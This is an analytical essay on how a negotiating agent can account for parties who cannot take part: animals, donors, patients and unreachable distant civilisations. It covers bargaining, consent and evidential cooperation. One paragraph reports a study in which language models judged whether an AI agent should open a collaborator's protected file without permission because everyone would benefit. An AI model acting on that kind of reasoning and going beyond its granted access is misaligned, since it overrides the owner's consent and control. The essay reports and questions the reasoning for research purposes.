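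*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that seeing 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney barely helped language models predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in the other, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. If an absent party has left a record, A should therefore show B the record itself rather than rely on a chatbot that speaks for the party.

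Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, and the other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A proxy for laboratory animals can consider only their best interests, since the animals never had an opinion about medical research.

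A also needs to know how much people would gain or lose. Suppose the project requires building work that would benefit 75 neighbours by 1 unit each and harm another 25 by 10 units each. A prediction that the neighbours want the work would be right about three-quarters of them, but the work would leave the 100 neighbours 175 units worse off in total.

### What everyone would have agreed to

A can also ask what all the affected parties would have agreed to if they could have negotiated. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would occupy. We can similarly imagine someone choosing between the three plans without knowing whether they will be A, B or one of the animals.

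Suppose plans 1 and 2 leave the animals 30 units worse off with probability *p*, which might be the chance that fish larvae can suffer. A chooser who is equally likely to be any of the three parties and wants the best result on average will pick the plan with the highest total.

| *p* | Plan 1: 18 − 30*p* | Plan 2: 17 − 30*p* | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
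| 0.15 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 11 | 13 |

Plan 3 is better than plan 1 when *p* is above 1/6, and better than plan 2 when *p* is above 2/15. When *p* is 0.15, the best plan depends on B's constraints. Plan 1 is best if B has none. If B has an own-acts constraint, plan 1 is unavailable, and A should propose plan 3 rather than plan 2, which B would also accept.

Rawls argued that people behind the veil should guard against the worst position they might end up in, rather than go by averages. A chooser who did that would pick plan 3 if there were any chance that the larvae could suffer. So before A can use the veil, it has to decide how cautious the chooser should be.

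A also has to decide who is behind the veil, since Rawls had citizens in mind, not fish. The patients who might take the drug are absent from the talks too, and they may prefer plan 1. If plans 1 and 2 are worth 4 units more to them than plan 3, plan 3 beats plan 1 only when *p* is above 0.3, and beats plan 2 only when *p* is above about 0.27. A's answer would be biased if it counted only the absent parties who stand to lose.

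Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should estimate what the affected parties would agree to. Because fully simulating the negotiations takes a lot of computation, a system could follow an existing rule in ordinary cases and simulate the bargaining in unusual or high-stakes ones. One way they define the ideal agreement is the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains of everyone affected.

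This formula works badly for the animals. Plan 3 leaves them as well off as no deal would, so its product is 7 × 6 × 0 = 0, the same as for no deal. If the parties could divide plan 3's 13 units freely, for instance by spending some on better housing for animals the laboratories already keep, the product would be highest when each party got 4⅓ units. That is a large share for a party that contributes nothing and that plan 3 doesn't harm. The animals get so much because the formula treats every party as able to block the deal. It would make more sense for A to use the formula for the two laboratories and set a separate limit on what the animals may lose.

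The proposal's other idea, that an agent should spend more effort on an estimate when doing so is likely to be worthwhile, is easier to apply. Suppose A thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. The average is 0.225, so A would choose plan 3, for a total of 13. If A could find out which figure was right, it would choose plan 1 in the first case, for a total of 16.5, and plan 3 in the second. The average total would then be 14.75, so A should be willing to spend up to 1.75 units on finding out.

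Levine and colleagues tested their proposal on four language models. Their 240 main cases included an AI agent deciding whether to open a protected file without permission when it can't contact the research collaborator who owns it. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would benefit only the rule-breaker. In the hard ones, it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. When told to follow rules, the models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. When they chose between the two methods, they fell in between on both accuracy and length.

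The researchers decided which answers were correct and wrote the cases so that the better answer depended on who would benefit. The results therefore show that models can take an absent person's interests into account when they are fairly clear. A negotiating agent would have to estimate those interests itself, while working for a client who might gain from a low estimate.

### What a better-informed party would want

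People sometimes want things because they are misinformed, so A might ask what an absent party would want if it knew more. Philosophers call this idealisation. For example, a patient who refused a drug because of its side effects might have accepted a new version without them. This inference is fairly safe because it changes one fact and leaves the patient's aims unchanged.

Other corrections are much riskier. Suppose a patient refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, and someone who thinks the religion is false argues that the patient would have accepted one if fully informed. That conclusion comes from the arguer's view of the religion, not from anything about the patient. Idealising an animal is harder still. A mouse that understood drug research might volunteer out of sympathy for patients or object to the injustice of being used, and we can't work out which from anything about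 real mice.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how people can favour themselves in this way without noticing. It discusses cooperation between agents who can never make contact, each of whom needs a rule of thumb for taking the others' values into account. An agent may believe its rule is neutral when it chose the rule because of its own situation. The post gives the example of "Straightforwardists", whose priorities most others share, and "Complicatedists", whose priorities are unusual. The Straightforwardists are happy with crude reasoning, which tends to favour popular causes, while the Complicatedists take great care that no minority loses out. Each group wrongly assumes that everyone else will reason as it does.

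A laboratory could make the same mistake by counting only harms that experiments have firmly established. This rule favours whoever gains from doing things whose harms are hard to measure, even though it sounds neutral. A can test such a rule by asking whether it would accept the rule if its own losses were in doubt. It can also write down what the absent party is known to want, then list each correction separately to see which ones change the answer. If the case for plan 1 depends on correcting the party's values, and not just its factual beliefs, A should be very suspicious of that case.

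### Putting losses on a common scale

The totals above assume that one unit of loss to the animals matters as much as one unit of gain to a laboratory. That assumption could easily be wrong, because the laboratories' units stand for things like money and reputation, while the animals' stand for pain. If the possible loss were 60 units, plan 3 would beat plan 1 once *p* exceeded 1/12. If it were 15, *p* would have to exceed 1/3.

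Ord faces a similar problem when he asks how much moral trade could achieve. Even if we could express the gain on every moral view as a percentage, we would have no clear way to average the percentages, and many views are incompatible with measuring moral differences at all.

Variance normalisation is meant to put different parties' values on a common scale. It gives each party's values the same spread by dividing them by their standard deviation over a set of options, so no party gets more influence just by using bigger numbers. The version CLR describes accounts for how much is commonly at stake for each set of values, and gives more weight to rare chances to help values that are usually hard to benefit. CLR warns that some values could still predictably lose out if people often settled for acts that are merely good on balance instead of the best ones available.

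If we apply the method to only the three plans and the no-deal option, the standard deviations are about 3.9 for A, 3.3 for B and 15*p* for the animals. The animals' expected loss of 30*p* therefore becomes a loss of 2, whatever the value of *p*.

| Option | A | B | Animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2.56 | 2.44 | −2 | 3.00 |
| Plan 2 | 2.30 | 2.44 | −2 | 2.74 |
| Plan 3 | 1.79 | 1.83 | 0 | 3.62 |
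| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan 3 wins for any *p* above zero. A one-in-a-million chance that the larvae suffer would count as much as certainty, because the method discards A's information about how much they stand to lose.

Using a wider set of options can avoid this, but then the result depends on which options we include. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the laboratories add a plan 4, under which they gain nothing and the animals are certain to lose 30 units. Nobody would choose it, but adding it raises the animals' standard deviation from 1.5 to about 11.5. Their loss under plan 1 then counts for only 0.26, and plan 1 beats plan 3 by 4.2 to 3.2. Two laboratories that wanted to run the experiments could make plan 1 win by listing a plan that neither would ever carry out.

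A more basic objection is that some parties have more at stake than others. If an experiment would cause animals agony and bring the laboratories a modest profit, giving both the same spread would hide the most important difference between them. Variance normalisation makes more sense when A knows which options a party prefers but not how strongly.

A often doesn't need an exact exchange rate. If *p* is 0.1, plan 3 beats plan 1 only if the possible loss is more than 50 units. Judging whether the loss could plausibly be that large may be easier than deciding whether it is 30 or 35.

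### Interests and claims

So far, A has treated the absent party's losses as interests, which A can weigh against other people's gains. But the absent party may also have a claim, meaning that others may not do something to it without its consent, even if they would gain more than it would lose. Because the party is absent, it can't give that consent.

Plan 3 could also raise this problem. Suppose it needs cells that people donated for an earlier study, and the laboratories can no longer reach the donors. Each donor might lose very little if the laboratories used the cells, so weighing interests would favour going ahead. But if the donors agreed only to the earlier study, they may have a claim against any other use.

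Levine and colleagues suggest that simulating a negotiation can help estimate what absent parties want. In their hard cases, the agent may reason that the owner would waive their property rights because the damage serves the owner's interest. This reasoning is fairly persuasive if, for example, someone breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire. It is much less persuasive when the people predicting consent would benefit from it, as the laboratories would.

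Correctly predicting what someone would want is different from having their consent. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions help only with the question. Earp and colleagues report a similar objection from some critics of predictors based on population data, who said that using even accurate predictions would not respect the patient as an individual. A relative who decides for a patient also has authority from the law or the patient, whereas A has no such authority.

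A can sometimes get consent before the party becomes unreachable. Earp and colleagues discuss having a predictor draft a person's medical instructions while the person can still correct and approve them. The laboratories could likewise ask future donors which later uses they would allow.

If every interest came with a claim, A could do almost nothing. A successful drug will take sales from rival companies, for example, but the laboratories don't need the rivals' permission to develop it. A reasonable starting point is to recognise claims against being seriously harmed or used, including having one's body, property or private information used, and to treat other effects as interests only.

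If animals have claims of this kind, A can't justify plan 1 by showing that *p* is below 1/6. It would have to treat *p* as the chance of wronging the animals and set a limit on that chance. (Entering the claim as an infinite loss would let even a tiny *p* override everything else.) A limit of 5 per cent would rule out plans 1 and 2 when *p* is 0.1, although both have higher totals than plan 3.

### When a partner refuses on someone else's behalf

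If B refuses to experiment on fish larvae, A may learn something about the larvae as well as about B. This depends on whether B would have answered differently if the larvae had been different.

Suppose A starts with a 10 per cent chance that the larvae can suffer, and B has studied them. B gains from plan 1, so it will probably accept in either case, but it would refuse 30 per cent of the time if the larvae can suffer and 5 per cent if they can't. A refusal raises the probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.045), or 40 per cent, well above the 1/6 at which plan 3 becomes better. An acceptance lowers it only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.855), or about 8 per cent. A refusal is stronger evidence because B gives up its gain from plan 1 by refusing.

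If B's rule covers all animals whether or not they can suffer, B would refuse whether or not the larvae suffer, so the probability that they do stays at 10 per cent. A can find out whether B's rule is this broad by asking what B would do if new research showed that the larvae feel nothing. If B would still refuse, its refusal isn't evidence that they suffer, though it might give A a reason to reconsider what people owe to animals.

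A should also ask where B got its information. If both laboratories read the same study, A has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again just because B found it convincing. For the same reason, ten partners who all relied on that study would add little more evidence than one.

When B's refusal is evidence about the larvae, A should keep using the new estimate even if B later agrees. Suppose B refuses plan 1 and then accepts it for an extra 3 units. The payment may have outweighed B's concern, but it hasn't made the larvae any less likely to suffer. With the estimate still at 40 per cent, plan 3 has the highest total, so A should not go ahead with plan 1 just because B has agreed to it.

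B can also be wrong about what the absent party wants. It might refuse to work with a patient group's medical records to protect the patients' privacy, even though the patients have publicly asked researchers to use them. A should then give the patients' own statements more weight than B's refusal, as a hospital should prefer a patient's written instructions to a relative's guess. If B still refuses to take part, A would have to find another partner for that work.

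## Partners who can never be contacted

Until now, A could make B an offer and see how B responded. Now suppose B is too far away for any message ever to reach it. B can't sign a contract, reject a plan or return a favor, and A has to guess B's values, as it does with any other absent party. It is also unclear why A should consider those values if it doesn't already care about B. Evidential cooperation gives A a reason based on A's own goals.

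### The donation game

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) explains the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D, without talking to each other. Each reply of C earns the other 19 people $2 each, and each reply of D earns its sender $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. In the letter, the organiser tells them they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems such as this one.

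If everyone replies C, each person gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. A person does best by replying D while the others reply C, which pays $43, and worst by replying C while the others reply D, which pays nothing. Replying D always earns a person $5 more than replying C, whatever the others do, so D is the right choice under standard game theory.

Oesterheld recommends C. Choosing C gives a person reason to expect more of the others to choose it too, because the others think in the same way. This is easiest to see if the other 19 are exact copies of that person in identical surroundings. The person can't cause the copies to do anything, but it would be very strange if they chose differently. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

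C can be the better choice even if the participants aren't copies. If choosing C raises the probability that each of the others chooses C by *d*, it brings in 38*d* dollars on average and gives up 5 dollars. C is therefore better if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 participants, *d* would only have to exceed about a quarter of a percentage point.

This argument relies on evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what we should expect to happen if we perform it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, and recommends D. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies by supporters of the idea, acknowledges that causal decision theory has a lot of academic support, but argues that nobody should be very confident in it because it also gives implausible advice in several thought experiments.

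Even if the argument is sound, it matters less when A can see what B does, because A then learns little about B from its own choice. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth. The argument matters more when A can learn about its partners only by reasoning about them.

### From the game to distant civilisations

Oesterheld also assumes that the universe is vast, or that there are many universes, so some distant beings reason much as we do. Many of them will have goals different from ours. If they care about what happens in our part of the universe and we care about what happens in theirs, the situation resembles the donation game.

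In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with hardly any suffering left. They can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to them, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of art but with a lot of suffering, which she could relieve with little sacrifice. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. Both do better by their own standards if both help.

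Oesterheld argues that A should help even agents who can't do anything for A's values, because A's choice may be evidence about the choices of agents who can. A may be unable to help those agents. But A gains nothing by helping agents who don't reason in this way.

### Who can take part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that a partner must meet to gain from this kind of cooperation.

| Condition | A partner who fails it |
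|---|---|
| It cares about the state of the world | someone who cares only about their own acts or state of mind |
| It cares about places where other cooperators may live | someone who cares only about their own surroundings |
| Others can work out its values well enough | a civilisation whose aims nobody elsewhere could guess |
| Others have the power to help it | the Namuhs |
| Everyone gains from the compromise | the two monarchs |

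The Namuhs are an imaginary species who understand decision theory very well but care only about Namuhs, who couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We could know exactly what they want and still be unable to provide it. In another example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have 100 tons of steel. Any steel that one uses for the other's goal is an equal loss to their own. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

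The third condition may seem impossible to meet because human values are fragile, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues: a plan that leaves out one small part of them could produce a nearly worthless future. His example is a mind that has almost all our values but lacks our dislike of boredom, and so replays a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld agrees that values are fragile but doubts that they are that fragile, since endless repetitive happiness is still much better than a world full of suffering. A also doesn't have to help one particular species. A slightly wrong guess will still help somebody if many different values exist close together, though it may help nobody if they form small clusters with nothing in between.

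### Partners who follow rules

A partner with a moral constraint can still meet the first condition if it also cares about outcomes. Oesterheld accepts that his argument appeals only to the consequentialist part of a partner's values, because the benefit of cooperating lies in what it makes likely elsewhere. But he points out that most people who follow rules also care about outcomes. He doubts that many defenders of rule-based ethics would be indifferent to reducing torture in the universe, even indirectly. The philosophers who would turn the trolley but not push the man, for example, have such mixed values.

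Some people also care whether others keep the rules. Oesterheld notes that many people who avoid lying strongly dislike it when others lie, and that most people not only don't want to commit murder but also want fewer murders to happen. These are wishes about the world, so A can help fulfill them from a distance, for example by making its own society more honest. A should preferably do this without lying, because a partner with a robust constraint would not want A to tell one lie even to prevent ten others.

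We can infer that A cannot break a constraint that covers only the acts of its distant partner, B, because nothing A does is B's act. If B's rule forbids B to experiment on animals, A does not break it by experimenting on them, though B may have other reasons to dislike the experiments. The constraint does limit what B will do in return.

Suppose A loses 1 unit by helping B. B could help A through animal experiments, worth 10 units to A, or through cell cultures, worth 4. A benefits only if helping B makes B's help sufficiently more likely. If B has no moral constraint against animal experiments, the increase has to be more than 10 percentage points, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If B has the constraint, the increase has to be more than 25 points. If half of the partners like B have it, B's help is worth 7 units on average, and the increase has to be more than about 14 points. B's constraint can therefore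 prevent cooperation even though it doesn't forbid anything A does.

It is harder to say what a participation constraint would forbid when the partners can never make contact. B's decision to cooperate is evidence that agents like A will serve B's values, perhaps by means that B's rule forbids. But B has made no agreement with A and hasn't contributed to what A does. If B's rule covers only causal contributions, cooperating doesn't break it, but B may refuse if the rule also covers hoping to benefit from a forbidden act. A can avoid the problem by helping B only in ways that B would be willing to use itself.

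### Guessing what distant partners want

A cares about B's values only where they concern surroundings like A's own. Oesterheld calls these B's far values, as opposed to its near values, which concern B's own surroundings. For example, someone may support legalising cannabis and still be uncomfortable if their daughter starts smoking it. A therefore learns little about what to do from B's feelings about its own family.

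Psychologists have hardly studied what people want for alien civilisations, but they have studied attitudes to other distant things, such as future societies. In a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, participants imagined how a change such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change would affect society in 2050. They supported the change if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty, wealth and technology mattered less, or only in a few cases. If distant agents have similar priorities, A could help many of them by making its own society kinder, even without knowing their particular rules.

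Oesterheld regards these results as tentative. The researchers didn't ask about overall welfare, so participants may have valued kindness only as a sign that people would be better off. People also disagree about what counts as moral behaviour. And findings in social psychology often fail to replicate or to apply in new situations such as this one.

A could also study people who already reason superrationally, but there are too few of them for a useful survey, so Oesterheld looks at groups who seem likely to accept the argument. Members of LessWrong, an online community interested in rationality, were about ten times as likely to give the evidential answer as the causal one to a standard puzzle in decision theory. They were also overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in Western countries. Philosophers' answers to the same puzzle were only weakly related to their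 other views. Oesterheld calls this sort of evidence "very weak", since little can be inferred from it about civilisations unlike ours, and even similar ones may have developed different values by chance. Early supporters of the argument may also be unusual, as computer users were in 1970.

The other approach is to study how values arise. Oesterheld expects nearly all distant agents to have evolved or to descend from beings that did, so a value that evolution tends to favour should be more common than one that humans acquired by accident. Cultural evolution then affects which of these agents discover superrationality. They may tend to be open-minded and interested in abstract questions, for instance. But some civilisations will destroy themselves before they have much influence, and others may hand control to artificial minds with different values. Oesterheld concludes only that we can get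 "at least weak evidence" about distant values. (Idealising them adds the further risk that A will make them look like its own.)

He therefore looks for actions that don't require much knowledge. One is to make sure that future agents, who may know more, can and will cooperate. Another is to favour widely shared concerns, such as welfare and justice, over purely local ones. Few distant agents will care about the United States, and those who do may disagree about whether it is good. This advice has limits too, because an agent that cares only about an unusual goal would lose if everyone moved their resources to shared goals.

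### How much cooperation is worthwhile

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats the problem as bargaining between agents who don't know each other's values. Each agent has a type, which represents its values and circumstances, and a belief about how common every other type is. An agent's total utility is the sum of what all agents, wherever they are, contribute to its values. When there are very many agents, its own contribution to that total hardly matters.

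Suppose there are only two types, A's and B's, and A believes that any other agent is of B's type with probability *p*. Compromising is worthwhile for A if

*p* × (gain from each agent of B's type) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (loss from each agent of A's type).

The loss appears on the right because A's decision is also evidence about agents who share its values. If A gives up resources for B's sake, it should expect the others of its type to do the same, which leaves fewer resources for A's values. If each of B's type would contribute 6 units and each of A's type would give up 2, *p* has to be at least 25 per cent.

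The gains can shrink quickly as *p* falls. Treutlein considers agents who divide their resources between the two sets of values, with diminishing returns. In a simple version, each agent has 1 unit of resources and gives a share *x* to the other type's values. If contributions are worth the square root of the resources, the average contribution to A's values is

(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*.

This is highest when *x* = *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). If both types hold the same belief *p* about each other, the results are as follows:

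| Belief in the other type, *p* | Share given to the other type | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *p* falls, A expects fewer agents to help it, and each gives less. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly when returns diminish faster, as they do if the value of a contribution is the logarithm of the resources.

Judging from how the model works, it can also represent uncertainty about constraints. A can treat partners with and without a constraint against animal experiments as two types with the same goals but different permitted acts. A then weights what each type would contribute by how common it thinks that type is.

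The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values, or else some agents could have done better without any doing worse. He argues against choosing the weights by variance normalisation, because it can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution instead, since agents who can't communicate might each expect the others to pick it.

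However, the Nash solution requires a no-deal outcome, and it is unclear what that means when there are no talks to break down. The agents might pursue their own values, or they might act to strengthen their bargaining position. A compromise among everyone may also be unstable, because a smaller group could do better by cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein shows that if the agents outside such a group respond by pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise. His model assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs about how common the types are, which is doubtful for civilisations that have never met.

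### Simple rules for cooperating

People could not do these calculations for every decision. In the CLR post on cooperation heuristics, Lukas Gloor recommends simple rules, such as helping other value systems considerably when it requires little sacrifice and not hurting them for small gains. Someone who rejects evidential cooperation could follow these rules for ordinary reasons, so being wrong about the theory would do little harm. The rules would also keep A from breaking a rule for little gain when distant partners might care about it.

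Gloor suggests concentrating on values we can observe on Earth, because we know best how to help them. If distant agents reason the same way, they will help the values they know, some of which may be ours. He also sees no great advantage in trying to help every possible value system. With more participants, each one gets a smaller share of the others' attention, so having more agents doesn't by itself make cooperation more valuable.

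Participants' values differ in how common, well known and easy to help they are, so people with unusual values may lose out if everyone supports only the most popular causes. Gloor suggests sometimes choosing a rarer value system at random and working out how to help it.

This works only if people follow the rule they think they are following. Gloor calls failing to do so "superrationalizing". The Straightforwardists did it in their own favour, but people can also do it at their own expense. Someone with unusual values might spend all their effort on a popular cause, trusting that others will seek out and help rare values like theirs. They haven't done this themselves, so they have no reason to expect it of agents who think like them. A plan to help a rare cause if a die lands on six five times in a row is similarly worthless if the person would ignore the result.

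Gloor says he isn't convinced that evidential cooperation should strongly affect what people do. He thinks honest attempts to be impartial might at least make mistakes equally likely to favour any set of values, but he acknowledges his practical proposal leaves a lot to intuition.

### Whether similar reasoners have different values

One objection is that A's influence over any single distant agent must be tiny. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* answers with an example from Oesterheld. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, a small chance of being correlated with each agent can make it very likely that A is correlated with many. This reply fails if the chances aren't independent, for example because A is correlated either with all of them or with none. It also doesn't show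 that the correlated agents have values different from A's.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler accepts evidential cooperation in theory but thinks people should ignore it in practice. He argues that when two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also shapes their values. If Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, her choice is much more likely to match that of her pre-lunch self than that of a random superrational agent elsewhere in the universe, but her pre-lunch self already shares her values.

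Buhler adds that agents must process evidence in similar ways, and that even a change of mood might break the correlation. Some correlated agents may still have different values, but he thinks we have no reliable way to work out what those values are, so anyone who tries to help them is more likely to waste resources than to gain. He published the essay with a warning that it may not reflect his current views.

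Supporters reply that A may not need to know who its partners are. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends making any advanced AI systems we build cooperative towards other value systems, which would probably benefit many agents whose values we can't identify. This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty about values, but it doesn't help if nearly all the agents correlated with A share A's values.

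DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this gives humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too, a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should change what they do. He later commented that the argument "basically holds up", though he did not consider it especially important.

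If this is right, Treutlein's model implies that A gains little from cooperating. He argues that *p* can include doubts about whether agents are similar enough, so weak correlation with agents of B's type has the same effect as having few of them. If *p* is 10 per cent in the simple version above, A should give agents of B's type 1.2 per cent of its resources and gains only 0.6 per cent, which errors in guessing B's values could easily cancel. If *p* is zero, A gains nothing.

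In the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, one supporter defends a more abstract kind of correlation. Agents with very different values might all consider the same general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. Their situations could be similar when they make that choice, even if their later actions differ. Another commenter called this "a huge crux" and was not convinced.

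The reply may be weaker for partners with strict constraints. A consequentialist can make the commitment without reservations, but B could commit only to helping in ways its rules allow, and might reject an open-ended promise to serve unknown values. A and B would then be choosing differently, so A's decision would be weaker evidence of B's. A could make their choices more alike by limiting its commitment to help that breaks neither its own rules nor those it thinks its partners are likely to hold.
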